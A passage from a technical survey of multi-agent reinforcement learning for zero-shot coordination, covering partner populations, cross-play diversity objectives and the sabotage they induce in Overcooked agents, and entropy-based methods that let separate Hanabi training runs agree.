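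With ten training partners, this method matched or beat a single cooperator in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Removing either the grouping or the selection made it worse. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, because the method trains several best responses and the study lists 40 million training steps for each.

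In Counter Circuit, Ni and colleagues also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners and tested the resulting agents with 25 new ones. Both methods improved with larger pools, but the specialists improved more. An earlier study, *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that an agent adapted better to strangers as its number of training partners rose from 15 to 45, even with the same total amount of training. The agent adapted worse when its training partners covered only part of the range of possible behaviours.

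A single cooperator in Overcooked can therefore generally handle more partners, although it may use them inefficiently. The quality-diversity population could still have been unusually hard to learn from. Training a group of specialists on that population would help to test this. If the difficulty was in learning one policy for all partners, the specialists should recover much of the lost score.

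### Who the test partners are

The result also depends on which strangers the cooperator meets. Hedayatian and colleagues took theirs from a benchmark that Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *ZSC-Eval* (2024). It prepares test partners in three steps:

1. Train many partners, each with the game's normal reward plus random rewards or penalties for selected events. Train a best response to each partner at the same time, using only the normal reward.
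2. Count how often each event occurs when the best response plays, and choose a set of partners whose responses differ as much as possible.
3. Add less skilled versions of the chosen partners from earlier in training.

The second step uses the determinant of a matrix that compares every pair of responses. In the landmark example, we can describe "always A" by the counts (1, 0) and "always B" by (0, 1). The determinant is 1 if one agent always walks to A and the other always walks to B, but 0 if both always walk to A, no matter how different their paths are.

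The benchmark scores a cooperator by dividing its return with a partner by the return of that partner's best response. Earning 40 of a possible 50 points with a weak partner scores 0.8, while earning 80 of a possible 200 with a strong partner scores 0.4. Ranking by average return would favour the second result.

To check the test partners, Wang and colleagues had people play with cooperators from five training methods in two kitchens. They then compared the methods' ranking with people to their ranking with three kinds of artificial partner:

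| Test partners | Rank correlation, Coordination Ring | Rank correlation, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In the 2024 benchmark, populations of 36 generally trained better cooperators than populations of 12, but the improvement was clear only in kitchens with several recipes. In two standard kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods scored nearly the same, and even plain self-play did well. All the methods scored lower with expert test partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger populations helped less with the experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training populations contained too few different experts.

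Choosing events by hand limits how well these partners represent real ones, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It also favours HSP, whose training partners learn from similar random rewards. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second with the benchmark's partners but third with people. This advantage may help explain why HSP came first in the Hedayatian study, but not why the quality-diversity population came last, since FCP, MEP and TrajeDi did not train with such rewards either.

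Gessler and colleagues consider the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination because so many failures in it come from unfamiliar situations. The quality-diversity cooperator may have scored badly partly because its training partners, despite their varied event counts, rarely led it into the situations that the test partners created.

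## Low cross-play as a diversity objective and the sabotage it causes

Partners can behave differently and still need the same response from a cooperator. A designer can rule out such superficial differences by counting two strategies as different only if they do poorly when paired with each other. Several methods do this by training each new team to get a high return when its own members play together and a low return when they play with members of existing teams.

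*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which two teams divide the work in the same way, but their cooks take different routes around the kitchen. Under this rule the teams count as playing the same strategy, because mixed pairs deliver as much soup as the original teams.

The same paper derives a reason to look for low cross-play returns. Suppose a designer keeps a set of conventions and meets every stranger with whichever one works best. If strangers follow a new convention π with probability p, adding π to the set raises the average return by at least

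p × [ J(π, π) − max J(π, πⱼ) ]

where the maximum is over the conventions πⱼ already in the set. In the corridor, if the set already contains "keep left", the bracket is 0 for another left-keeping team and 1 for a right-keeping team. Training can increase the bracket but has no information about p, so it may produce a convention that no stranger will ever follow.

### How LIPO trains a population

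Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, made this difference the training objective of a method called LIPO. They prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, which justifies using a low cross-play return as a sign of different behaviour. For each joint policy π_A in a population, LIPO maximises

J_SP(π_A) − λ max J_XP(π_A, π_B)

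where J_SP is the self-play return, J_XP is the cross-play return, and the maximum is over all the other joint policies π_B. Training repeats four steps:

1. Every team plays with itself.
2. Members of each team play with members of every other team.
3. For each team, the method finds the other team with which it has the highest cross-play return.
4. It updates each team to raise its self-play return and lower that one cross-play return.

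Using the maximum instead of the average prevents a team from copying one rival and making up for it by failing with all the others.

In the corridor, suppose one team always keeps left while a second team is learning. Ordinary training makes a walker in the second team more likely to go right only if its partner goes right more than half the time. Adding the extra term with λ = 1 lowers that threshold to a quarter. If both walkers' initial probabilities of going right are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, small exact updates then lead to "both right" from seven out of eight starting points, compared with half under ordinary training.

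Subtracting cross-play can also find a solution that random play rarely reaches. In a game by Sarkar and colleagues, two players each make three left-or-right choices without seeing each other's. One prize depends only on the first player's first choice and the second player's last choice, so random players win it a quarter of the time. The other requires one exact sequence from both players, which random play produces once in 64 games. The first team learned to win the easy prize. With a weight of 1 on cross-play, a second team that did the same would score zero, because its players could win that prize just as well with members of the first team. Across ten random starts, the second team consistently learned the exact sequence. A method that rewarded different action probabilities almost always produced two teams that won the easy prize.

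Some behaviours differ but are fully compatible, so the cross-play term does not reward the differences between them. LIPO can encourage this variation by giving each agent its own random code and rewarding actions that reveal the code, much as DIAYN rewards states that do so. Charakorn and colleagues tested this in a game where two moving points have to meet at one of four landmarks. Four teams found all four landmarks with or without the codes, but the codes made their routes more varied.

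In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one of eight LIPO teams favoured tomato and lettuce salad, and another favoured chopped onion. Two pairs of teams still shared a favourite recipe, but Charakorn and colleagues found that training with LIPO populations produced more robust cooperators than training with populations from earlier methods.

The objective can still score a population that repeats strategies above one that covers them all. Rahman and colleagues calculate its value for four teams in a game where agents can meet at any of four corners. If each team uses its own corner, the population scores 36 − 48λ. If the teams use only two corners, with two teams at each, it scores 40 − 40λ. The repetitive population scores higher at every positive weight λ.

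### How sabotage raises the score

Agents from two different teams may do badly together because their strategies clash, or because one agent stops cooperating as soon as it is paired with an unfamiliar partner. The objective rewards both kinds of failure equally. Refusing to cooperate is often easier to learn, since a team can keep its usual strategy with familiar partners.

To do this, an agent needs to recognise its teammates. In another kitchen example from Sarkar and colleagues, a cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place. A teammate picks it up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook treats its partner as an outsider and spoils the game. They call this signal a *handshake*. It barely lowers the team's self-play score, and afterwards the team may cook in the same way as every other team. Hardly any stranger would follow such a convention,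 so p is close to zero and adding the convention to the set gains almost nothing.

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents a reason to act against partners who behave differently, and that such agents may be unsuitable for working with people.

Sabotage does not even require a signal. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a game in which both players choose once, at the same time. The first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and both receive the amount shown:

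| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an existing team plays (B, E) and earns 1. A second team could play (A, C), which also earns 1. Swapping members between the teams would then produce (A, E) and (B, C), both worth 0. The second team could instead play (A, D), which earns slightly less than 1. Swapping members would then produce (A, E), worth 0, and (B, D), worth −1.

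| Second team | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective | Objective at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B, E), a copy | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0.50 |
| (A, C), a true alternative | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (A, D), sabotage | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 + 0.5λ | 1.15 |

Sabotage scores highest whenever λ is above 0.2. But D earns less than C whatever the first player does, so a reward-maximising player would never choose it. A cooperator would also learn nothing new from a partner that plays D, because A is the best reply to both C and D.

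### ADVERSITY and imagined hands in Hanabi

One way to discourage sabotage is to keep agents from identifying their partner. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ADVERSITY, which trains a new agent whose conventions clash with those of an existing agent, the *repulser*.

The method relies on the fact that Hanabi players cannot see their own cards. The same history of hints and plays fits many possible hands, and the likelihood of each hand depends on the conventions behind those hints and plays. A *belief model* is a network that estimates these likelihoods for one agent's conventions. At each turn, ADVERSITY takes five steps:

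1. The new agent chooses an action based on what it has seen.
2. The program picks the repulser as the partner with probability λ, and otherwise picks a copy of the new agent.
3. It draws a possible set of hidden cards from a belief model that fits this choice, as if the corresponding conventions had produced the whole history.
4. It plays out the new agent's action and the partner's reply with these imagined cards.
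5. It reverses the sign of the reward if the partner is the repulser.

The new agent acts before the program picks a partner, and the same history can lead to either choice, so the agent can't use a handshake to identify its partner. Playing a card it knows is unplayable would also hurt the team in imagined self-play, which is at least three times as common as imagined play with the repulser.

ADVERSITY trains seven versions of the new agent, following an earlier method called off-belief learning (OBL). The first version treats all previous actions as random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. Each later version interprets actions through the conventions of the version before it. λ starts at 0.25 and falls by 0.08 per version until it reaches zero, so the last three versions train without the repulser. Their conventions are still incompatible with the repulser's, which suggests that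 the incompatibility does not depend on continuing to reward the agent for failing with the repulser.

Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a simpler form of LIPO, which plays whole games either in self-play or with the repulser and reverses all rewards in the latter. They counted a sabotage whenever an agent played a card that the revealed information showed to be unplayable. The table gives the average cross-play score with each repulser and the number of sabotages per game:

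| Repulser | Score, simple objective | Sabotages, simple objective | Score, ADVERSITY | Sabotages, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot, which favours hints about rank | 0.00 | 2.36 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot, which favours hints about colour | 0.01 | 1.14 | 2.98 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates people | 0.00 | 2.17 | 7.48 | 0.05 |
| An OBL agent | 0.00 | 2.04 | 9.07 | 0.09 |

All the new agents averaged about 24 out of 25 in self-play. Those trained with the simple objective also sabotaged about 1.6 times per game with repulsers they had not trained against, so the behaviour generalised to unfamiliar partners. ADVERSITY's rates were close to the 0.06 per game that OBL agents reached in self-play, where such moves came from mistakes and risky bets.

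The simple objective achieved lower cross-play scores, so it did better by its own measure, but ADVERSITY's scores are more informative about the conventions. With Rank Bot as the repulser, separate ADVERSITY runs scored 24.1 when paired with one another, so they must have found nearly the same alternative, which used colour hints to mark playable cards. Separate runs of the simple objective against Rank Bot scored only 0.6 together. ADVERSITY was less consistent with Color Bot and the OBL agent as repulsers, where separate runs scored 10.9 and 8.3 together.

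The method works only in games where players take turns, see each other's actions and have hidden information to reinterpret. It also needs a simulator and a lot of computation, and Cui and colleagues consider the amount of computation its main limitation.

### CoMeDi and mixed play

In the standard version of Overcooked, the cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing hidden to reinterpret. An untouched plate proves that the partner doesn't know the handshake. Sarkar and colleagues therefore make such situations a normal part of self-play. Their method, CoMeDi, adds a third type of episode, called *mixed play*:

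1. Pick a random step in the episode.
2. Until that step, take each player's action at random from either the new policy or an existing one, and do not train on this part.
3. From then on, let the new policy control both players and train it on the task reward.

A cook who sees an untouched plate may now be in the final part of a mixed episode, where sabotage would cost reward. CoMeDi trains its teams one after another, and each new policy π maximises

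J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJ_M(π, π*)

Here π* is the existing policy with the highest cross-play return, and J_M is the return from the final part of mixed play.

The researchers tested how β affects handshakes in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions and must each move one or two positions at each of two steps. They earn a point whenever they land on the same position, so the maximum is 2. A player who steps off the line ends the game with a penalty. After training a first team with ordinary self-play, the researchers trained a second team to differ from it:

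| β | Self-play return | Cross-play return | Games with a step off the line | Games with perfect cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed play, the second team sometimes stepped off the line in cross-play, and it also did worse in self-play. At β = 1, it repeated the first team's moves in about a quarter of the games. At β = 0.5, the best setting in this game, the second team also learned a useful new convention. It scored 1.38 with a hand-written partner that preferred moving left, compared with 0.38 for the first team.

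Mixed play works only if repeating a handshake lowers the agents' reward. Otherwise, Sarkar and colleagues note, agents can repeat it at every step and recognise each other again. Lauffer and colleagues add that sabotage doesn't always depend on recognition. In their matrix game, the players observe nothing before they choose, so neither mixed play nor reinterpreted beliefs would stop the second team from playing D.

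### Rational Policy Gradient

Lauffer and colleagues instead limit which policies the search may use. Every policy has to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

maximise O(π₁, …, πₘ), subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some partner policy π′

O is the diversity objective and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′. In the matrix game, the best-response requirement rules out D, because C earns more than D with any partner. It allows C, the best response to A, and E, the best response to B. The best remaining pair of teams is (A, C) and (B, E).

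Checking every possible partner to enforce this constraint would be hard, so Rational Policy Gradient builds the constraint into training. It gives each learning agent, called a *base agent*, its own training partner, called a *manipulator*. The base agent is trained to maximise its reward with its manipulator. The manipulator is trained to influence what the base agent learns, so that the base agents end up different from one another.

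Let θᵢ be the parameters of base agent i, φᵢ those of its manipulator, and U(θᵢ, φᵢ) the return they earn together. Each round of training has four steps, where α₁, α₂ and α₃ are learning rates:

1. Copy every base agent and let each copy learn with its manipulator: θᵢ′ = θᵢ + α₁ ∇U(θᵢ, φᵢ), with the gradient taken over θᵢ.
2. Let the updated copies play with themselves and each other to estimate O(θ₁′, …, θₘ′).
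3. Update the manipulators to raise this objective: φᵢ ← φᵢ + α₂ ∇O(θ₁′, …, θₘ′), with the gradient taken over φᵢ.
4. Give each real base agent an ordinary update with its manipulator: θᵢ ← θᵢ + α₃ ∇U(θᵢ, φᵢ).

Because the manipulators do not play in the step 2 games, they affect O only through what the copies learned in step 1, so the gradient in step 3 has to pass through that learning update. In the corridor, a manipulator could keep right until its base agent also learned to keep right. The base agent would then clash with left-keeping walkers, but it would never have earned a reward for blocking anyone. The manipulators have no role after training.

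The diversity objective in the experiments was each agent's self-play return minus 0.25 times its average cross-play return. Lauffer and colleagues also gave the base agents a small amount of ordinary training with each other, called *partner play*. Without it, a manipulator could lower cross-play returns by keeping its base agent from ever encountering the situations that other partners create. The researchers have no proof that the base agents always become best responses.

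### The cramped kitchen

Lauffer and colleagues compared three methods in Cramped Room, the smallest of the standard Overcooked kitchens. They use "adversarial diversity" to mean maximising self-play and minimising cross-play without any protection against sabotage.

| Method | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

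Recordings of the games show that agents trained with the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners could not serve any soup. This sabotage made their strategies look almost perfectly incompatible when measured by cross-play alone. Under Rational Policy Gradient, the objective still rewarded low cross-play, but agents earned as much with partners from other teams as with their own teammates. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that Cramped Room contains very little real diversity, because agents there fail together only if training rewards sabotage. In the same kitchen, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents had a gap of only 2 points, which supports that conclusion.

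However, another experiment in the same study found two conventions that clash in Cramped Room. The researchers froze a self-play agent and used Rational Policy Gradient to train a partner to expose its weaknesses. The return fell from 240 to 4.6. The frozen agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, which is just as sensible. Agents trained together can apparently learn to cope with either direction, and partner play, which had a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked, gave them some practice. So the cross-play return of 240 shows that good agents can work together in this kitchen, but not that every pair of them can.

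The method found different strategies in STORM, a grid game in which two agents collect red and green coins and earn a reward if they present the same colour when they meet. The manipulators led one base agent to collect red coins and the other green. In cross-play, the two agents began with opposite colours, then adapted by collecting a matching coin, which earned them part of the reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play reward to zero. When the researchers added a square that took 0.1 points from both agents for every step either stood on it, CoMeDi's agents used it to lower the cross-play return further. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient avoided the square.

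In the larger kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, separate runs with Rational Policy Gradient also worked together much better than separate self-play runs. This included self-play runs with a higher entropy coefficient, which often settled on the same strategy in simpler kitchens. The improvement did not extend to a version of STORM where agents could not see their partner's position. A sensible partner chosen to expose weaknesses reduced the reward of an agent from the diverse population from 0.98 to 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a self-play agent. Agents from the diverse population seem to gain much of their robustness from reacting to what their partner does.

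### CoMeDi's human study and the later criticism

CoMeDi had done well with people two years before this criticism. Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions and then one agent to work with all of them. They did the same without mixed play, and with a method called ADAP that rewards different action probabilities. Twenty-five people played short games with each agent. The table gives the average scores:

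| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi even outscored an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 in games with eight other people.

These results are consistent with the sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues found. CoMeDi's final agent learned partly by playing with itself and partly by imitating recordings of each of the eight conventions in self-play. Those recordings did not include play with unfamiliar partners. A cooperator that trains by playing directly with such a population would encounter the sabotage.

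The study also doesn't isolate the value of diversity, because the CoMeDi agent was better at the game. When paired with a copy of itself in Coordination Ring, it served 5.36 dishes per game, compared with 3.47 for the self-play agent and 3.06 for the agent without mixed play. Most people also didn't rely heavily on the additional conventions. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from the human games to the eight conventions. For 20 of the 25 people, the most common match in Coordination Ring was the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. But nobody followed a single convention throughout, so some knowledge of the others may still have helped.

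The final agent had no memory and could break a pattern it had established with a person earlier in the game. In tests with artificial partners, it usually did well but sometimes did clearly worse than plain self-play. In Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, when paired with an agent trained on a model of human play, it served 2.94 dishes, while the self-play agent served 4.52.

### Competence in every situation

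Requiring each policy to be a best response to some partner still leaves room for sabotage. Whether a policy is a best response depends only on the return it earns with that partner, so it can behave in any way in situations the two never reach. A cook could work perfectly with one partner and stand still as soon as anyone else took a different route.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, address a similar gap in a method that alternates between two tasks. It generates partners with whom the current cooperator does badly, then trains the cooperator with them while keeping the earlier partners in the population. The generator looks for a partner π that maximises *cooperative regret*, the difference between what the partner could earn with its best response and what it earns with the cooperator π_C:

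regret = J(π, BR(π)) − J(π, π_C)

A partner who fails with everyone has no regret, but a poor partner can still have a high regret if it does even worse with the cooperator. Adding λJ(π, BR(π)) to the objective guarantees a minimum level of competence. If R_max is the highest return any team can earn and R_min is the lowest return any partner can earn with the cooperator, the chosen partner satisfies

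J(π, BR(π)) ≥ (λR_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

For example, with R_max = 240 and R_min = 0, λ = 1 guarantees a return of at least 120 with the best response, and λ = 3 guarantees at least 180.

This guarantee covers only games that start from the usual starting state. A partner could meet it by cooperating well in the situations its best response leads to and badly in all others. ROTATE therefore also applies the objective to situations that arise during play with the cooperator. A partner that stops cooperating in those situations loses the return it could have earned with its best response from that point on. CoMeDi's mixed play works on a similar principle. In Overcooked and a food-collecting game, Wang and colleagues found that ROTATE's cooperators scored clearly higher with unfamiliar partners than those trained by earlier methods.

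Lauffer and colleagues mention another approach, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), that searches for difficult partners only among those a generative model can produce. This limits sabotage as long as the model rarely produces saboteurs.

### Generating partners with a world model

All these safeguards require extra computation. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiments, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play, and adding Rational Policy Gradient roughly tripled that time. Rational Policy Gradient's gradients are also noisy, so each update needs many games.

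LIPO and CoMeDi also need more games per update as the population grows. If an update needs b games of each type and the population has m teams, LIPO plays bm games per update and CoMeDi plays b(m + 1). *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) reduces this to b games per update, regardless of population size. The method uses a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what happens after both players act. The first agent and the model train together for 20 to 80 million steps, depending on the kitchen. Each later agent trains on games that the model simulates and needs only 2 to 6 million steps.

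The simulated games also replace mixed play. A model can continue from any situation, so the new agent can practise self-play from every situation reached in real cross-play games, whereas a CoMeDi episode provides only one such starting point. Loo and colleagues tested this idea in the four-landmark game, adding a boundary that ended the episode if an agent crossed it. LIPO agents crossed it in 59% of cross-play episodes, CoMeDi agents in 9% and the new agents in about 1%. For this test, they calculated the outcomes exactly instead of predicting them with a learned model.

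In Overcooked, eight agents trained with the world model averaged 12.4 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play across five kitchens. Loo and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the agents are effective but incompatible, but the result from the Cramped Room kitchen makes this doubtful. Agents there served 10.2 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play, although Lauffer and colleagues had found that good agents in this kitchen need not fail when paired. Loo and colleagues did not measure sabotage in Overcooked, so some of the gap may come from agents blocking each other.

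They also trained cooperators with memory on populations from all three methods. With new partners from the same three methods, the cooperators averaged 5.8 dishes for the world model, 5.7 for LIPO and 5.1 for CoMeDi. In a study with 40 people, all three scored about the same. LIPO has no protection against sabotage, but its cooperator had no obvious disadvantage. Charakorn and colleagues had predicted something like this, reasoning that partners who refuse to adapt would teach a cooperator to go along with whatever its partner is doing.

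## High entropy in Hanabi as a way to make separate runs agree

Training with a varied population prepares an agent to cooperate with partners whose conventions differ. The opposite approach aims for collapse across runs, so that every training run reaches the same solution, preferably one that requires no arbitrary choices.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents choose one of three actions at the same time. Both receive the amount shown:

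| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play earns the highest return, 2, when both agents choose the first action or both choose the second. If half of the runs settle on each, two agents from different runs earn 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging 0. The third action earns 1 with every partner. Designers who train their agents separately would therefore do better if all the agents chose the third action, even though this halves the self-play return.

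### Other-Play and symmetry

Swapping the labels of the first two actions for both agents doesn't change any reward in this game. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of actions, observations and states that leaves a game unchanged. A joint policy is *symmetry-equivariant* if every symmetry leaves it unchanged. "Both third" has this property, and so does choosing evenly between the first two actions. "Both first" does not, because the swap turns it into "both second".

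Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for zero-shot coordination, trains each agent with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. It maximises the average return over the symmetries φ:

J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

In the three-action game, the relabelling either swaps the first two actions or changes nothing. "Both first" therefore scores an average of (2 − 2)/2 = 0, while "both third" scores 1. In the lever game, the odd lever, worth 0.9, scores highest by the same calculation.

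Hu and colleagues used the permutations of Hanabi's five card colours as symmetries. In every training game, each player saw the colours under its own random permutation, so the pair could not agree on a special meaning for a red hint. The researchers added this to SAD, an existing self-play algorithm, and trained 12 agents with each version. In some versions, the agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

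| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. When different people played with the two agents using the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two.

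Permuting the colours did not remove every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Relabelling the colours does not affect this rule because the rule treats them all alike.

Other-Play also requires a list of the symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. If the list is incomplete, agents can still form other conventions. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which uses OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked with hidden information. They relabelled only the ingredients and got an average cross-play return of 117 when each agent saw the kitchen centred on itself. An earlier study had reported 47 with a fixed map,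 where the agents also formed conventions about particular places in the kitchen.

### When Other-Play has several answers

Separate runs may learn different policies even with a complete list of symmetries. In an example from Treutlein and colleagues, two players each pull one of two identical levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

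In the first round, the two players can only choose at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. When both players follow the same rule, their average return is 0.5, the highest possible under Other-Play. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so their average return is −0.5. In the experiments, some runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch.

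Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by training up to 32 candidate policies per run and choosing among them with a scoring function that every run shared. This brought cross-play close to the best possible level. But the function was a randomly initialised network, so designers would have to agree on an arbitrary choice in advance, which zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. A shared preference for simple rules would be less arbitrary and could favour repeating.

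### What the entropy theorem guarantees

Forkel and colleagues found a way to make runs agree that does not require knowing the symmetries. They keep ordinary policy gradient but increase the entropy coefficient α. At each step, the parameters move in the direction

∇J(π) + α E[ Σ γᵗ ∇H(π(· | τₜ)) ]

where H is the entropy of the agents' next actions and τₜ is everything that has happened up to step t. The first term raises the return, and the second makes the agents' choices more random.

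Their theorem applies to every finite Dec-POMDP. It assumes a *tabular softmax* policy, which has a separate logit for each action after every possible history of observations and actions. There is then a finite threshold α′ with three consequences for every α above it:

1. The update is zero at exactly one joint policy.
2. That joint policy is symmetry-equivariant.
3. Gradient flow, meaning exact updates in infinitely small steps, reaches it from any starting point.

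Runs from different starting points therefore end with the same policy, and their cross-play return equals their self-play return. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy updates of finite size, as in real training. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present that case only as a conjecture. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks either, so experiments have to test whether the effect carries over to them.

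When α is very large, the entropy term dominates, and the updates have only one resting point, close to uniformly random play. As α falls, this point moves gradually, and no second one appears until α reaches the threshold. While there is only one resting point, its policy must be symmetric. If relabelling changed the policy, the result would be a second resting point, because relabelling leaves the game unchanged.

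We can calculate the threshold value of α for the three-action game. At a resting point, the difference between two actions' logits equals the difference between their expected returns divided by α. If the partner is more likely to choose the first action than the second by a small probability d, the first action earns 4d more. If the agent chooses each of these actions with a probability of about p, its own probabilities of choosing them then differ by about 4pd/α. This difference is smaller than d when α is greater than 4p and larger when α is less than 4p, so the threshold is α = 4p. Solving for p gives about 0.274 and a threshold of about 1.10, which is within the range of 1.0 to 1.2 that Forkel and colleagues found.

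Doubling all the rewards in a game would also double its threshold, so coefficients from different games are not directly comparable.

### Why the reward must not include future entropy

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* is similar to Forkel and colleagues' method, but it counts entropy as part of the return, so agents have a reason to seek out situations where they can act randomly later. Forkel and colleagues' update, like the entropy bonus in PPO, makes choices more random in the situations agents reach, but doesn't reward them for reaching situations that allow more randomness.

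To show why this matters, they add a second round to the three-action game. This round takes place only if the agents earn 2 in the first, and each agent then chooses among ten actions that all earn nothing. If both agents always choose the first action in the first round, they always reach the second, where random play gives a joint entropy of 2 log 10, or about 4.6. If they choose at random in the first round, they gain 2 log 3 of entropy but reach the second round only two times in nine, for an expected total of about 3.2. The maximum-entropy objective therefore rewards them for settling on "both first" or "both second", and raising α strengthens the incentive to break the symmetry.

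### Choosing the likeliest action after training

Above the threshold, agents may act so randomly that they play badly. In the three-action game with α = 1.2, they choose the third action about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%, for an average return of 0.69. Forkel and colleagues therefore make the policy *greedy* after training, meaning it always takes its most likely action. This raises the return in this game to 1.

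This works because, once training converges, the most likely action is also the one with the highest expected return. But that return assumes a partner who still acts randomly, and the best action with such a partner may not be the best with a greedy one. With a uniformly random partner in the lever game, each of the nine 1-point levers earns 0.1 on average and the odd lever earns 0.09. High entropy therefore favours the nine levers, which are interchangeable across separate runs, while Other-Play chooses the odd one. Forkel and colleagues give a similar example in which two agents choose among three actions and earn 3 for matching on either of the first two, or 2 for matching on the third. High entropy leads to an even choice between the first two, which earns 1.5 on average, although always choosing the third would earn 2.

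A random partner can also make a useful action seem not worth taking. In another of their games, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob gains 10 points for naming it correctly or loses 10 for naming it wrongly. Alice can send one of two signals that have no penalty and no fixed meaning, show Bob the pet for a penalty, or end the game for 1 point. When the penalty is 3 points, agents trained with coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 learn to show the pet and earn 7. When it is 8, showing the pet would still earn 2, but above the threshold Alice ends the game for 1 because Bob's guesses are too random to justify the penalty. The agents in the climbing game missed the 11-point pair for a similar reason, but a high entropy coefficient keeps partners random throughout training, not just at the start.

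High entropy does not help separate runs agree in the corridor. If α is above 0.5, the agents end up choosing sides at random, as in the XOR game. Making their policies greedy then turns any slight remaining preference into a fixed side, and agents from separate runs again pass each other only half the time.

### The results in Hanabi

Hanabi turned out to suit the method very well. Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with memory at an ordinary entropy coefficient of 0.01 and at a higher one, which was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. In cross-play, every player came from a different run. The table gives the scores after making the policies greedy:

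| Players | Self-play at 0.01 | Cross-play at 0.01 | Self-play at higher coefficient | Cross-play at higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the higher coefficient closed almost the entire gap and lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. The cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised method. With five players, a gap of about 2 points remained, but a different network design reduced it to 0.14.

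Lauffer and colleagues had noticed the same effect in smaller versions of Hanabi with three and four colours. They suspected that it depended on the simpler game or on their agents' lack of memory. Forkel and colleagues' results show that it depends on neither. Their agents without memory needed much higher entropy coefficients than those with memory before separate runs became compatible.

The size of the improvement with two players is uncertain, because each score comes from only four runs. Another four runs with the same listed settings at 0.01 scored 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. Wolski and colleagues warn that cross-play scores often cluster around several distinct values, so a few runs can give a misleading average. The improvements with three to five players are much too large for this to explain.

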